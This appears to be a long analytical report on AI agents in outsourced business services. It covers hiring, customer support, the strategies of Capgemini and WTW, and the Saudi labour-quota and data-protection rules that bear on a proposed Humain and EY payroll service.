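Jabarian and Henkel also estimate costs, though not from PSG's actual accounts. To avoid overstating the savings from AI, they cut PSG's estimate for a human interview by a third and raised a supplier's list price for an AI one. They estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one. An AI interview costs $1.30, $2.06 or $3.03 depending on the supplier, plus $10,000 to set up. At the lowest AI price, the set-up cost pays for itself after 8,475 interviews in the low-wage country and 1,972 in the high-wage one. At the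 highest AI price, it never pays for itself in the low-wage country.

Even in the good case, the direct saving is small. If the AI had interviewed all 67,056 applicants at $1.30 each, PSG would have saved about $69,000 over three months, after subtracting the set-up cost. This estimate leaves out the recruiters' review time. The extra hires are probably worth more than the direct saving. At the measured rates, if AI had interviewed every applicant instead of a human, about 660 more people would have started work, provided PSG's clients had jobs for them.

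Wages in Saudi Arabia are higher than in the Philippines, and job quotas for citizens limit how much cheap foreign labor a provider can use, so AI interviews should pay for themselves sooner there. It is less certain that they would work as well. The Philippine jobs consist of talking to strangers in English, which is also what the interview tests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that an interview can reward a way of speaking that is unrelated to job performance. That risk is greater when the job is reconciling accounts. A Saudi service would also have to handle several Arabic dialects over a bad phone line, which the experiment did not test.

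### AI help for support staff

The best-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), looks at an AI tool that helps people rather than replacing them. It followed 5,172 human support agents at a software company. During customer chats, the tool suggested replies that workers could use, change or ignore. The company introduced it to different teams at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those still waiting.

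Workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average, a figure The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also reports. At that rate, 87 people could serve the same number of customers as 100 did before. Less experienced workers gained most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an early version of the study, reports that customers were happier and fewer staff left, but that the most skilled workers got no significant help.

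In accounting the pattern was reversed, with junior staff gaining less than experienced colleagues. The difference in the work may explain this. The support tool seems to have suggested the replies that the best workers used, so a newcomer could often send one unchanged, and a customer who got a wrong answer would write back within a minute. No customer writes back about a wrong ledger entry, so a junior accountant has to notice the problem alone, possibly months later.

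The tool used a relative of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that is now several generations old. Newer models can solve many problems without a person, so the 15% is a poor forecast of what an AI-run support line would save today. But better models do not automatically mean better service. In a more recent field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI assistance improved conversations with customers but not how well their problems were resolved, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers. A client that measures only customer satisfaction or politeness might pay for this kind of improvement, so a support contract needs a service level for resolved problems, such as the share of customers who do not have to contact the company again within a week.

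### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies that tried to replace support staff later had to take back part of what they had said.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. After one month, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

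The figure of 700 is not obviously inflated. 700 people working 160 hours each would have to finish a chat every three minutes to handle 2.3 million in a month, which is possible only if the chats are short or each person handles several at once. It is less clear how many of the chats would have taken place without the assistant. Customers who would not wait 11 minutes to ask about a payment date may well ask if the answer comes immediately.

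In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with lower quality. Klarna started hiring people again, in flexible remote jobs, so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. These figures are Klarna's own, and it has not published the quality measurements behind its decision to hire again. The lower quality and the reported savings are compatible if the assistant handles simple questions well and the company had cut too many of the staff who handled the rest.

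In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer support jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its assessment had not considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to other ones or leave.

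The bank's number should have raised doubts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for nine people on a 38-hour week. To keep 45 people busy, each call would have to last about 51 minutes. The workers may have had other duties, and the bank has not published its calculation or any figures on the bot's quality and cost. But the case shows why an outsourcing client should ask for the total number of calls before and after a bot is introduced, as well as the number it answered, since a company whose bot takes 2,000 calls still needs more people if 3,000 new ones arrive.

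These cases are not unusual, according to the forum post *Where will call center workers go*, which mentions several companies that dismissed call centre staff and soon rehired them. The post puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and at pennies with an AI agent. The AI figure seems too low for spoken conversations. Jabarian and Henkel start from a supplier price of 8 cents a minute, or 77 cents for their typical interview of just under ten minutes. This is still far below $10, but the gap with $2 narrows once the cost of having a person deal with the calls that go wrong is included.

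### Call centre jobs around the world

Call centre employment is falling worldwide, as it eventually should if AI were replacing support staff on a large scale. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any previous quarter since the data began in 2009.

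Yet some countries that depend on this work are still adding jobs. In the Philippines, employment in contact centres and business process management rose by about 60,000 in 2025, to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that South Africa's outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year. Both figures come from industry associations, which have an interest in reporting good news, but nothing suggests that the figures are wrong.

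Both trends can hold because the fall in support jobs began in rich countries. For example, a hypothetical American bank has 1,000 support jobs at home and 500 in Manila. It moves 100 jobs to Manila and uses software to eliminate 80 more at home. Its Manila jobs rise 20% to 600, while its American jobs fall 18% to 820 and its total falls 5.3% to 1,420.

AI may even help move the jobs between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. A worker in Manila with translation software can serve customers in Madrid. Cheaper support could also lead companies to offer more of it, for example by answering the phone at night.

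The figures also cover different periods and types of work. The Philippine number is for one calendar year, whereas Revelio Labs measures from the end of 2023 into 2026. The Philippine number also includes back-office work that involves no phone calls, such as processing claims. Job growth in the Philippines is weaker than the industry had hoped. The industry originally aimed to grow from about 1.9 million workers in all outsourcing and IT services in 2025 to 2.5 million by 2028, but has since lowered its best case to 2.14 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's revenue is still rising while job growth slows. This could be because each worker is getting more done or because companies are moving into better-paid services.

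### Why the timing does not settle the cause

Revelio Labs points out that the decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The peak came 13 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is consistent with AI as the cause because companies need time to buy and install software. But the timing also fits many other causes. Companies that hired too many support staff during the pandemic may have cut back, and higher interest rates made most companies more careful about costs.

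Revelio Labs' comparison with other office work in middle-income countries is better evidence. Before ChatGPT, call centre jobs there grew in step with other administrative jobs. Since then, the other jobs have kept growing while call centre jobs have stalled or shrunk. A weak economy would probably have hurt both, so AI is a more likely cause. Changes that affect only call centres could also explain the difference, such as apps that let customers change bookings themselves. American politicians have also proposed rules to discourage companies from using call centres abroad, and The Straits Times notes that clients may postpone expansion before any such rule takes effect.

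Likewise, the Philippine industry's increase of 60,000 jobs does not show that AI displaced no workers, because the industry might have added 100,000 without AI. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar call centres that adopted AI at different times, much as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did with teams inside one company.

According to Revelio Labs, the outsourcing company Teleperformance wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcer, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Both companies presented these figures to investors, and the savings need not all come from employing fewer people.

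High turnover means that much of any reduction in staff could happen without layoffs. If 60% of a call centre's staff leave in a year, the operator can shrink by a tenth within about two months by hiring nobody. The people who lose out are then those who would have applied. The Straits Times cites an American study from August 2026 in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. The study describes this pattern without claiming that AI caused it.

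Call centre workers do not necessarily move to better jobs when they leave. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. Humain and EY's service would start without a large support workforce to lay off, so any job losses would mostly affect staff in its clients' departments, or young people who never get an interview.

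## How Capgemini and WTW are rebuilding outsourced services

Established outsourcers can introduce AI agents while their existing staff continue the work. Capgemini, a French technology services group, bought an outsourcing company partly to do this. WTW (Willis Towers Watson), an advisory and insurance broking company, is adding agents to a service it already runs.

### Why Capgemini bought WNS

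In July 2025, Capgemini agreed to buy WNS, an outsourcer based in Mumbai, for $76.50 a share, or $3.3 billion in cash excluding WNS's debt (Capgemini, 2025). It completed the purchase on 17 October.

Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, said that "Business Process Services will be the showcase for Agentic AI" in Outsourcing Today's *Capgemini to acquire WNS to create a global leader*. He argued that companies were adopting AI agents across whole processes, and that WNS would give Capgemini the size and industry knowledge to run those processes for them. Sharma (2025), in *Capgemini bets on agentic AI with WNS deal to revive growth*, also describes the companies as complementary, with Capgemini bringing AI and cloud skills and WNS bringing outsourcing and data analysis.

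Capgemini also wanted to sell more services to each company's existing clients. The two companies had combined revenue of €1.9 billion from digital business process services in 2024, according to Process Excellence Network. By February 2026, Capgemini had identified about 100 of these sales opportunities. domain-b's *Capgemini beats 2025 revenue target as WNS acquisition boosts AI-driven growth* reports that it had also signed a contract worth more than €600 million, which covers several business functions and involves agents. Capgemini does not appear to have published the contract's length. If it ran for six years, it would bring in about €100 million a year, or about 5% of the combined 2024 revenue.

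Capgemini bought an outsourcer, although it could have sold software and advice without one. An outsourcer keeps working for the client after a process has been redesigned, when a consultant would usually leave, and can keep part of any later savings. Capgemini's *2026 Capital Markets Day* (2026), a strategy announcement for investors, lists running clients' operations with AI agents among the company's main sources of growth.

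### What Capgemini's 2026 results show

Capgemini (2026) published results for the first half of the year, the first full half with WNS in the group.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €11.1 billion | €12.1 billion |
| Operating margin | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Net profit | €724 million | €498 million |
| Net debt at the end of June | €2.8 billion | €6.5 billion |
| Staff at the end of June | 349,400 | 417,600 |

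Capgemini's revenue grew 11.3% after adjusting for exchange rates, but much of that growth came from acquisitions. Marchandon (2026), in *Capgemini lifts 2026 revenue growth target on AI transformation demand*, cites a 24.7% rise in Operations & Engineering revenue as a sign of demand for AI-driven services. But that division includes WNS, and adding WNS's existing revenue would have produced a large rise even without new demand.

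Like-for-like growth is a better measure because it removes the effect of the purchase. Capgemini says its outsourcing business grew by at least 10% on this basis in the first half, and Capgemini (2026) reported the same for the third quarter. That is good growth for an outsourcer, though Capgemini does not say how much of it comes from agents' work.

Growth for the whole group is slower. Capgemini now expects revenue to grow 9% to 9.5% in 2026, including five percentage points from acquisitions, according to Telecompaper's *Capgemini upgrades FY revenue outlook again after solid Q3*. It expects growth of only 3% to 4% in the fourth quarter, when the previous year's figures also include WNS for most of the period.

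The operating margin barely changed, and Capgemini does not publish a separate one for outsourcing. Net profit fell 31.3%, mostly because of restructuring costs. Capgemini had said that buying WNS would add 4% to its 2026 normalised earnings per share, which exclude those costs. Normalised earnings per share fell 11.9% in the first half, as interest and tax rose. The forecast could still be right, since earnings might have fallen further without WNS, but shareholders have yet to see a clear gain.

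Capgemini had 354,700 staff just before it bought WNS, according to Deccan Chronicle, and 423,400 at the end of 2025. If nearly all of the 68,700 increase came from WNS, Capgemini paid about $48,000 per person. The share of its staff in lower-cost countries also rose, from 60% to 66%. The purchase was meant to build AI-run services, but it began by adding a large, mostly offshore workforce. Capgemini then shed 5,800 people, or 1.4%, in the first half of 2026. It does not say how many of them worked in outsourcing or whether AI agents took over their tasks.

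### How outsourcers charge for agents

Capgemini's published results do not include the share of contracts priced by outcome or the pricing of the €600 million contract. The company calls some of the people who install agents "Outcome Deployed Engineers", but the title is not evidence of how clients pay.

Many clients may not be ready for the more ambitious kinds of outcome pricing, such as paying the provider a share of the profit AI adds. In Genpact's *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026), a survey by another outsourcer, only 15% of companies had fully connected their AI spending to their profits and losses. A client that cannot measure the added profit will struggle to agree on the provider's share. A price per correct payslip avoids the problem because both sides only need to count and check the payslips.

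The 79% is also easy to overinterpret, because a company can have an agent "in production" if one department uses it for one task. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026) cites a separate survey in which only 22% of chief financial officers used AI to coordinate finance work across different systems, which an outsourcer's agents would need to do.

Genpact's accounts show that its technology business grew 30.3% to $405.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, while its core business services stayed flat at $980.3 million, according to Bee Spoke Investing (2026), in *G*, an investor's blog. These figures are consistent with agents making routine work cheaper and clients keeping the savings, but weak demand or lost contracts could also explain them.

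The blog also reports that Genpact's cash from operations fell from $526.2 million to $142.0 million over nine months, largely because clients owed it more money. The drop may have other causes, but pricing by outcome could make providers wait longer for payment, since the client has to check the result first. A new provider would have to cover wages and computing in the meantime.

### One enrolment at WTW

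WTW administers benefits, such as health insurance, for other companies' employees. It serves 12 million employees, dependants and retirees. PYMNTS reports that WTW built agents with Microsoft to pass employees' choices to the outside vendors that set up their cover. The agents now work with 160 vendors on behalf of more than 20 clients.

Suppose an American employee has a baby and wants to add him to her medical and dental plans. She enters the change on a benefits website and uploads the birth certificate. Someone has to check that she applied in time and that the plans cover the child. Each insurer then needs a record of the change, often in a different format, and the employer has to enter the new deduction in payroll.

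WTW's agents handle the step between the employee's choice and the vendors. An agent would prepare the record for each insurer, send it, and check that the insurer accepted it. If the dental insurer rejected the record because the baby's name did not match an earlier entry, the agent could look for the correct spelling and resend the record. These details follow common practice in benefits administration, and WTW's sequence may differ.

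WTW's analysts keep final control over eligibility and coverage decisions. In this example, an analyst would decide whether to accept an application that arrived two days late. It is less clear whether analysts approve every ordinary case or only those that need judgment. If they approve every case, the checking could use up much of the saving, as it did at PSG.

Keeping a person there makes sense because errors can be expensive. An agent that saves ten minutes of an $18-an-hour clerk's time saves $3 per change. But if the insurer never receives the baby's record, the family may learn of the error only when a hospital bill arrives. If such errors cost $5,000 on average, one additional error in every 1,667 changes would cancel the saving. Benefits work can therefore tolerate far fewer errors than the invoice example, which assumed a loss of $50 per error.

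PYMNTS reports a saving of tens of thousands of staff hours. The figure most likely comes from WTW, and no outside measurement appears to be public. It is also unclear what period the figure covers or whether it subtracts the time people spend checking the agents. A total of 20,000 to 90,000 hours would equal a year's work for 11 to 50 full-time staff, or an average of 1,000 to 4,500 hours for each of 20 clients. This is a useful saving on one tedious step, but it does not show that agents could run the whole benefits service.

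### What each company still needs

Capgemini acquired staff and clients and now has to change how the staff work. WTW already had staff and clients but needed software, while Humain is starting from its own platform.

| | Starts with | Still has to acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Capgemini | WNS's staff, clients and contracts | Agents that work reliably in WNS's processes; new prices that clients accept |
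| WTW | A running benefits service with established vendor links | Evidence that agents can safely do more than pass on choices |
| Humain, with EY | A platform, its own payroll and EY's expertise | Outsourcing clients, past cases from outside Humain, and people to handle exceptions |

WTW can limit the risk by introducing agents one vendor at a time. If an agent keeps sending faulty records to one insurer, WTW's staff can take over that connection again while agents keep handling the others. Humain would have no such staff unless EY, a subcontractor or the client provided them.

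Humain may need fewer outside connections than WTW, whose agents deal with 160 vendors. A Saudi payroll needs only a few, and Humain's platform already has the ones to the banks. This makes payroll a more realistic first service for a newcomer than American-style benefits, at least for clients with simple pay rules.

Humain could also follow Capgemini and buy an outsourcer. An outsourcer of WNS's size would cost more than the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing, and Humain also wants large sums for data centres. CNTXT brought Humain some clients and technical staff, but no payroll or bookkeeping workforce. A smaller outsourcer with Saudi clients would fit the plan better, if one were for sale.

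### Whether experience helps or slows an outsourcer

An outsourcer that has processed a client's invoices for ten years has a record of what went wrong and how people fixed it. It can test an AI agent on those cases before the agent handles live payments. It may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which warehouse always records deliveries late. But clients own much of this information, and a contract may stop the provider from using one client's records to improve another client's service.

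Trust is harder for a newcomer to earn. WTW's listing in SHRM's *Benefits*, a directory for personnel managers, advertises more than 40 years of experience in technology and outsourcing. A personnel director has reason to care about that, because an error could leave staff without health cover. WTW's *Employers set to rapidly expand AI use in health and benefits* (2026) found that most employers plan to use AI in benefits work within two years but lack the resources and governance to expand it responsibly. WTW has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells help with the problem. Still, such employers would probably rather ask their current provider than hire a new one.

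Capgemini's €600 million contract supports the view that clients value experience, since few would hand several functions at once to a company that had never run them for anyone else. The growth in its outsourcing business also suggests that clients are not leaving established providers in large numbers. Gandharv (2026), in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*, reports that Cognizant, a large American technology services company that competes with Capgemini, has made moving core business operations to agents one of its four growth priorities. Its more than 8,500 AI projects are weaker evidence of a lead, since the count could include anything from a small trial to a full process.

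Outsourcers also risk losing revenue from existing contracts, especially those priced per worker. If clients won a 20% price cut at renewal on the €1.9 billion business that Capgemini and WNS had in 2024, the group would lose €380 million a year in revenue. It would have to cut costs by nearly as much to protect its profit. Humain has no such revenue to protect and could offer a low price per payslip from the start.

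Changing a large existing workforce is expensive. Capgemini's other operating expenses, which include restructuring, rose from €401 million to €628 million in the first half of 2026, and the company expects to spend about €200 million more cash on restructuring this year than last. But the restructuring programme covers the whole group, including its much larger software and consulting business, and the operating margin fell mainly in continental Europe, so the higher costs may not come from WNS's staff.

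Genpact's flat core business is better evidence that old contracts hold an outsourcer back, but it still brings in nearly $1 billion a quarter, which pays for a lot of software and testing. For a large company with complicated accounts, an established outsourcer's experience probably outweighs its slower pace. Humain's chances look better with a company that still runs a simple payroll itself, because that company has no outsourcer to leave and could give Humain two years of its records for testing the agents.

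## Saudi rules on jobs and data

A Saudi company that hands its invoices or payroll to a service run by AI agents may need fewer accountants, and the law may then require it to employ fewer Saudi citizens. The company also gives the provider its employees' salaries and bank details, and remains responsible for that data.

### Quotas for companies and for occupations

Saudisation is a policy that requires private employers to fill set shares of jobs with Saudi citizens. Its main tool is Nitaqat, a quota on a company's whole workforce. EIG Law's *Saudi Arabia Saudization Updates* describes five bands, from Platinum to Red, based on the share of Saudis a company employs. The share a company needs depends on its industry and size. A company in the Red band can't, for example, get new work visas for foreigners. Vialto Partners' *Next phase of Developed Nitaqat Programme* (2026) reports that the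 required shares rose in most sectors on 26 April 2026.

The labour ministry also sets quotas for particular occupations, which apply whatever a company's Nitaqat band. The accounting quota was 30% from mid-2021 for employers with five or more accountants (Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development, 2023). The ministry then announced a quota of 40% from 27 October 2025, rising to 70% (Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development, 2025). The rate was due to reach 50% on 27 October 2026, according to the schedule in Argaam (2025), a Saudi financial news site.

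A Saudi accountant counts towards the quota only if they are accredited by SOCPA, the Saudi accountancy body, and earn at least SAR 6,000 ($1,600) a month with a bachelor's degree or SAR 4,500 with a diploma. Noqta's *Saudi accounting Saudization hits 50% on 27 October 2026* (2026) warns that a company can meet the quota by its own count and still be in breach because two accreditations have lapsed. Noqta sells software that checks for this, but the risk is real because the ministry automatically compares job titles, wages and accreditations.

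Sources differ on which jobs the accounting quota covers. Noqta counts 21 job codes, though its list has 22, while DLA Piper's *Saudisation of accounting and finance roles* lists 44 professions, from finance directors to clerks. An employer near the five-person threshold needs the ministry's own list to tell whether the quota applies.

The Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development (2026) reserved 69 more administrative occupations entirely for Saudis, even in companies with only one such worker. KSA Expats, a news site for foreign residents, lists data entry operators and human resources clerks among those covered from 5 April 2026. Compensation and recruitment specialists followed on 4 October, three days after Humain and EY announced their plan. Everyone who handles payroll exceptions for the service could therefore have to be Saudi, depending on how the ministry classifies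 their work.

The other rule sets a 50% quota for Saudi citizens in 17 finance professions (Nagraj, 2026, *Saudi Arabia tightens rules to boost employment of citizens in finance jobs*). It starts on 23 May 2027 and applies to companies with two or more people in those professions. The professions listed in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) are mostly analysts, advisers and investment staff, but they include financial control and treasury specialists.

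### A finance team of ten

Suppose a trading company in Jeddah has ten accountants, and AI agents take over enough of their work that two people can do the rest. The table shows how many Saudis the accounting quota requires for teams of different sizes, using the rounding method that Noqta takes from the ministry's guide.

| Accountants employed | 40% (October 2025) | 50% (October 2026) | 60% (October 2027) | 70% (October 2028) | From October 2029 |
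|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Five | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the 50% rate, the requirement falls from five Saudis to none. The last phase, which sets a 30% quota for companies with three or four accountants, would not apply to a team of two either. Both accountants could legally be foreigners unless another occupational rule applied. If one of them mainly typed in invoices that the agents could not read, that person would be doing data entry and would have to be Saudi. If both worked in any of the 17 listed finance professions, at least one would have to be Saudi from May 2027.

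The company would still have to meet the general quota. Suppose it has 100 employees, including 30 Saudis, and its required share is 30% (an invented figure). Five of its ten accountants are Saudi. If it cuts eight accounting jobs and keeps two Saudis, it has 27 Saudis among 92 employees, or 29.3%, which is one Saudi too few. If it keeps two foreigners instead, it is three short. Nitaqat therefore gives the company some reason to keep its Saudi accountants or to hire Saudis for other jobs.

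### Agents and outsourced work under the quotas

None of these quotas counts AI agents as either Saudi or foreign workers. The accounting quota is a share of the people in accounting jobs. Zawya reports that since 15 April 2026, only Saudis with contracts on Qiwa, the government's online labour platform, have counted under Nitaqat. An agent has no nationality or employment contract, so a company's Saudi share rises when an agent replaces a foreign clerk and falls when it replaces a Saudi clerk.

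Outsourced accountants appear to count towards the provider's quota, since the rule applies to each employer separately. This could partly restore the requirement that the Jeddah company escaped. If 20 such companies each keep two accountants, none has to employ a Saudi under the accounting quota, but if one provider employs those 40 people instead, 20 of them must be Saudi at the 50% rate. The provider can't avoid this by calling foreign accountants "agent supervisors", because the rule also covers the work people actually do.

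The quota may depend on whether Humain or EY employs these people. Noqta reports that accounting offices follow separate rates under the law on their profession, so an accountant at an EY office might come under a different quota from one doing the same work at Humain.

The accounting quota does not seem to apply if the provider's accountants work abroad for a foreign company. But the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Procedural Manual for Decision on Localization of “Remote” Customer Service Professions* reserves jobs serving customers by phone, email or chat for Saudis, whether a company hires the workers itself or outsources the service. The manual covers employers subject to Saudi labour law, so a foreign company without a Saudi establishment can still answer Saudi customers from abroad. It also excludes technical support and foreigners who work on the employer's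 own premises. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia begins implementing localization of customer service sector* (2022) describes a later scheme for all customer service jobs, including outsourced ones.

Tourism has a stricter rule. People Matters' *KSA Tourism Ministry bans outsourcing jobs reserved for nationals* reports that licensed tourism businesses may not send reserved jobs abroad and may outsource them within the Kingdom only to approved firms. The government could write a similar rule for accounting if it thought companies were using outsourcing to avoid the quota.

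Extending these rules to AI agents would be harder. The customer service manual dates from 2021 and refers throughout to workers, professions and job titles. A support line run entirely by AI agents employs nobody, so it would seem to comply with a rule meant to create jobs for Saudis. Any person who takes over a difficult call would still have to be Saudi.

### Whether the service would add Saudi jobs

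The service could increase Saudi employment by moving office work that Saudi companies now send abroad back to the country. It could also reduce employment by removing the entry-level jobs that the quotas were meant to open. The overall effect depends largely on where the replaced teams worked.

Suppose two Saudis at the provider, using AI agents, can replace any team of ten. Replacing a team abroad would add two Saudi jobs, while replacing a team in the Kingdom that included five Saudis would result in a net loss of three. The service would add Saudi jobs overall only if more than 60% of the teams it replaced were abroad. With seven Saudis per team in the Kingdom, as the 2028 quota will require, the threshold rises to 71%. Neither Humain nor EY has published an estimate of how much of the work would come from abroad.

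The share will probably vary by type of work. Saudi companies can apparently still send bookkeeping abroad, so there may be a fair amount of it to bring back. Since 2021 they have had much less freedom to use foreign call centres, so AI agents that answer Saudi customers would mostly replace work that Saudis do or could do. The government also offers incentives to set up call centres and technical outsourcing in the Kingdom, according to Amlak's *The decision to restrict remote customer service professions to Saudis*. A service with a large Saudi staff would fit that policy better than one with hardly any.

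Low entry-level pay may protect some jobs for a while. The wage floor of SAR 6,000 a month is about $10 an hour, compared with $18 in the earlier invoice example. At $10, a clerk with a reading tool costs $1.60 per invoice and the agent-run process costs $1.63. Adding the employer's social insurance contributions makes the agent-run process slightly cheaper, so the two cost about the same. Many accountants earn more than the minimum, and agents will probably get cheaper, but a company that already employs junior Saudis at this wage has little reason to replace them now.

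The new supervising jobs may not suit the people who lose the old ones. The accounting quota covers accounts clerks and bookkeeping clerks, which are entry-level jobs open to people with a diploma. Choi and Xie's study of accounting firms suggests that reviewing agents' exceptions takes more experience. A provider could train junior reviewers by having them keep some clients' books by hand, though serving those clients would cost more.

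Saudi labour data do little to show which effect will be larger. Arab News' *Nitaqat Al-Mutawar Program employs 550,000 Saudis in first phase, ministry says* (2026) reports that the current version of Nitaqat helped more than 550,000 Saudis into work over three years, against a target of 340,000. EY's *Saudi Arabia introduces next phase of Developed Nitaqat framework* (2026) reports that another 340,000 are expected over the next three years. The 550,000 figure comes from the ministry, does not separate office jobs from others, and may include many people employers would have hired without a quota. A more useful figure would be the number of Saudis under 25 in accounting jobs at the service's clients before and after those clients sign up.

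Humain's main response to the skills gap is Humain+, a training programme launched on 12 November 2026. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN launches new programme to build next-gen AI Talent* (2026) describes its aim as turning awareness of AI into practical ability. Alhamawi's *Humain targets Saudi Arabia’s AI skills gap with hands-on training* (2026) lists separate tracks for leaders, non-technical professionals, technical staff and students. Neither enrolment nor job results appear to be public, which is unsurprising within a month of the launch. The non-technical track could help a clerk learn to work with agents. But an AI course does not replace the experience needed to spot a wrong ledger entry, or the SOCPA accreditation that a Saudi accountant needs to count towards the quota.

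### Personal data in a payroll

Suppose a Riyadh retailer hires Humain to run its payroll, and Humain uses EY and a cloud company for parts of the work. Under the Personal Data Protection Law, which Saudi authorities have fully enforced since September 2024, the retailer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. Humain is a processor because it handles the data on the retailer's behalf, and EY and the cloud company are further processors under Humain. The retailer must choose a processor with adequate safeguards, set limits in the contract and check that Humain keeps to them. It remains responsible for the data after handing over the work.

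If Humain used the payslips to improve agents it sells to others, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would probably become a controller for that use, with its own legal duties to the retailer's employees. The contract should specify whether Humain may do this.

A payroll file can also contain more data than payroll work requires. The law gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data, such as fingerprints from an attendance machine. To calculate a salary, an agent needs to know that an employee took three unpaid days, but not which illness they had. The retailer can reduce the harm from a leak by removing such details before it sends the file.

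The law allows a controller to send personal data out of the Kingdom only for a permitted purpose, and the controller should send no more than that purpose requires. The destination must protect the data adequately, or the parties must use a safeguard such as standard contract clauses approved by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which enforces the law. If an engineer in India opens a payslip on a server in Dammam to fix an error, that probably counts as disclosing it abroad, even though the database stays in Saudi Arabia.

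If a data leak could harm the employees, the controller must notify SDAIA within 72 hours of learning about it and tell the employees without undue delay. Suppose an agent sends 300 payslips to the wrong people, and the retailer finds out at 6 p.m. on Thursday. It must notify SDAIA by 6 p.m. on Sunday, and the Saudi weekend takes up Friday and Saturday. The retailer therefore needs a contract that requires Humain to report a leak within hours and keep someone on duty who can trace which payslips went where.

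Fines can reach SAR 5 million ($1.3 million), and double that for repeated violations. Employees can also claim compensation in court. The retailer may be able to recover some of these costs from Humain, but only up to the contract's liability cap.

### Banks and state bodies

Under the Saudi Central Bank's outsourcing rules, a bank must get the central bank's written non-objection before it outsources a material function. The bank stays responsible for the work, and the central bank must be able to inspect the provider. Under the central bank's cybersecurity framework, banks should use cloud services located in Saudi Arabia or get explicit approval for ones abroad. A Saudi bank could probably use Humain's Saudi data centres more easily than a foreign cloud, but it would still have to show how it would keep operating if Humain failed.

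In *Ensure compliance with the requirements for working (remotely) in customer service occupations* (2021), the central bank told financial institutions to follow the rule reserving remote customer service for Saudis, list remote workers in their own records, and register them for social insurance. If Humain's AI agents answered a bank's calls and passed the hard ones to people, the bank would have to make sure those people were Saudi and properly registered, even if Humain employed them.

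The National Cybersecurity Authority's Essential Cybersecurity Controls set minimum requirements for government bodies, companies that belong to them, and private operators of critical infrastructure, so they could cover many of the service's likely first clients. The 2018 edition required these organisations to store their data inside the Kingdom. A 2024 revision appears to have dropped that requirement, but other government rules on classified data and cloud services can still require local storage. A ministry would therefore have to classify its files before it could decide which ones the service may handle, and where.

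### Storage, operation and the origin of the model

Humain can host data in Saudi Arabia, but a client also needs to know who operates the system and who made the model. HUMAIN ONE could run in several ways, each with different risks.

| Arrangement | Where the data are | Who operates the system | Who made the model | Main question for the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLAM on Groq's machines in Dammam | Saudi Arabia | Humain and Groq, an American company | Humain | Can staff abroad see the data? |
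| humain-m3 on Humain's own machines | Saudi Arabia | Humain | MiniMax, a Chinese company, for Humain | How has Humain tested the model? |
| HUMAIN ONE on Microsoft's cloud | Depends on the region chosen | Humain and Microsoft | Depends on the set-up | Do backups or support records leave the Kingdom? |
| A foreign developer's model, used over the internet | Abroad during each request, perhaps longer | The foreign developer | The foreign developer | Is there a legal basis for each transfer? |

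If Humain runs a model built in China on its own machines and controls the connections, the model does not send payslips to China, so its origin raises no transfer problem under the data law. The model can still make mistakes or have weaknesses that its developer left in. Humain released humain-m3 before safety training was complete, so a client would have good reason to ask for tests before using that model for payroll.

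Data stored in Saudi Arabia can still be subject to foreign law if a foreign company operates the servers. Under a 2018 law called the CLOUD Act, an American court can order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. A client can reduce this risk by encrypting stored data and keeping the keys itself. But agents usually have to read a payslip in unencrypted form to process it, so encryption protects stored data better than data being processed.

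A Saudi employer that allowed no data transfers abroad would need a second site inside the Kingdom to keep its payroll running after an attack like the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres. If it planned to use a foreign site in an emergency, it would have to arrange the legal basis in advance, because salaries would still be due on the same day during an outage.
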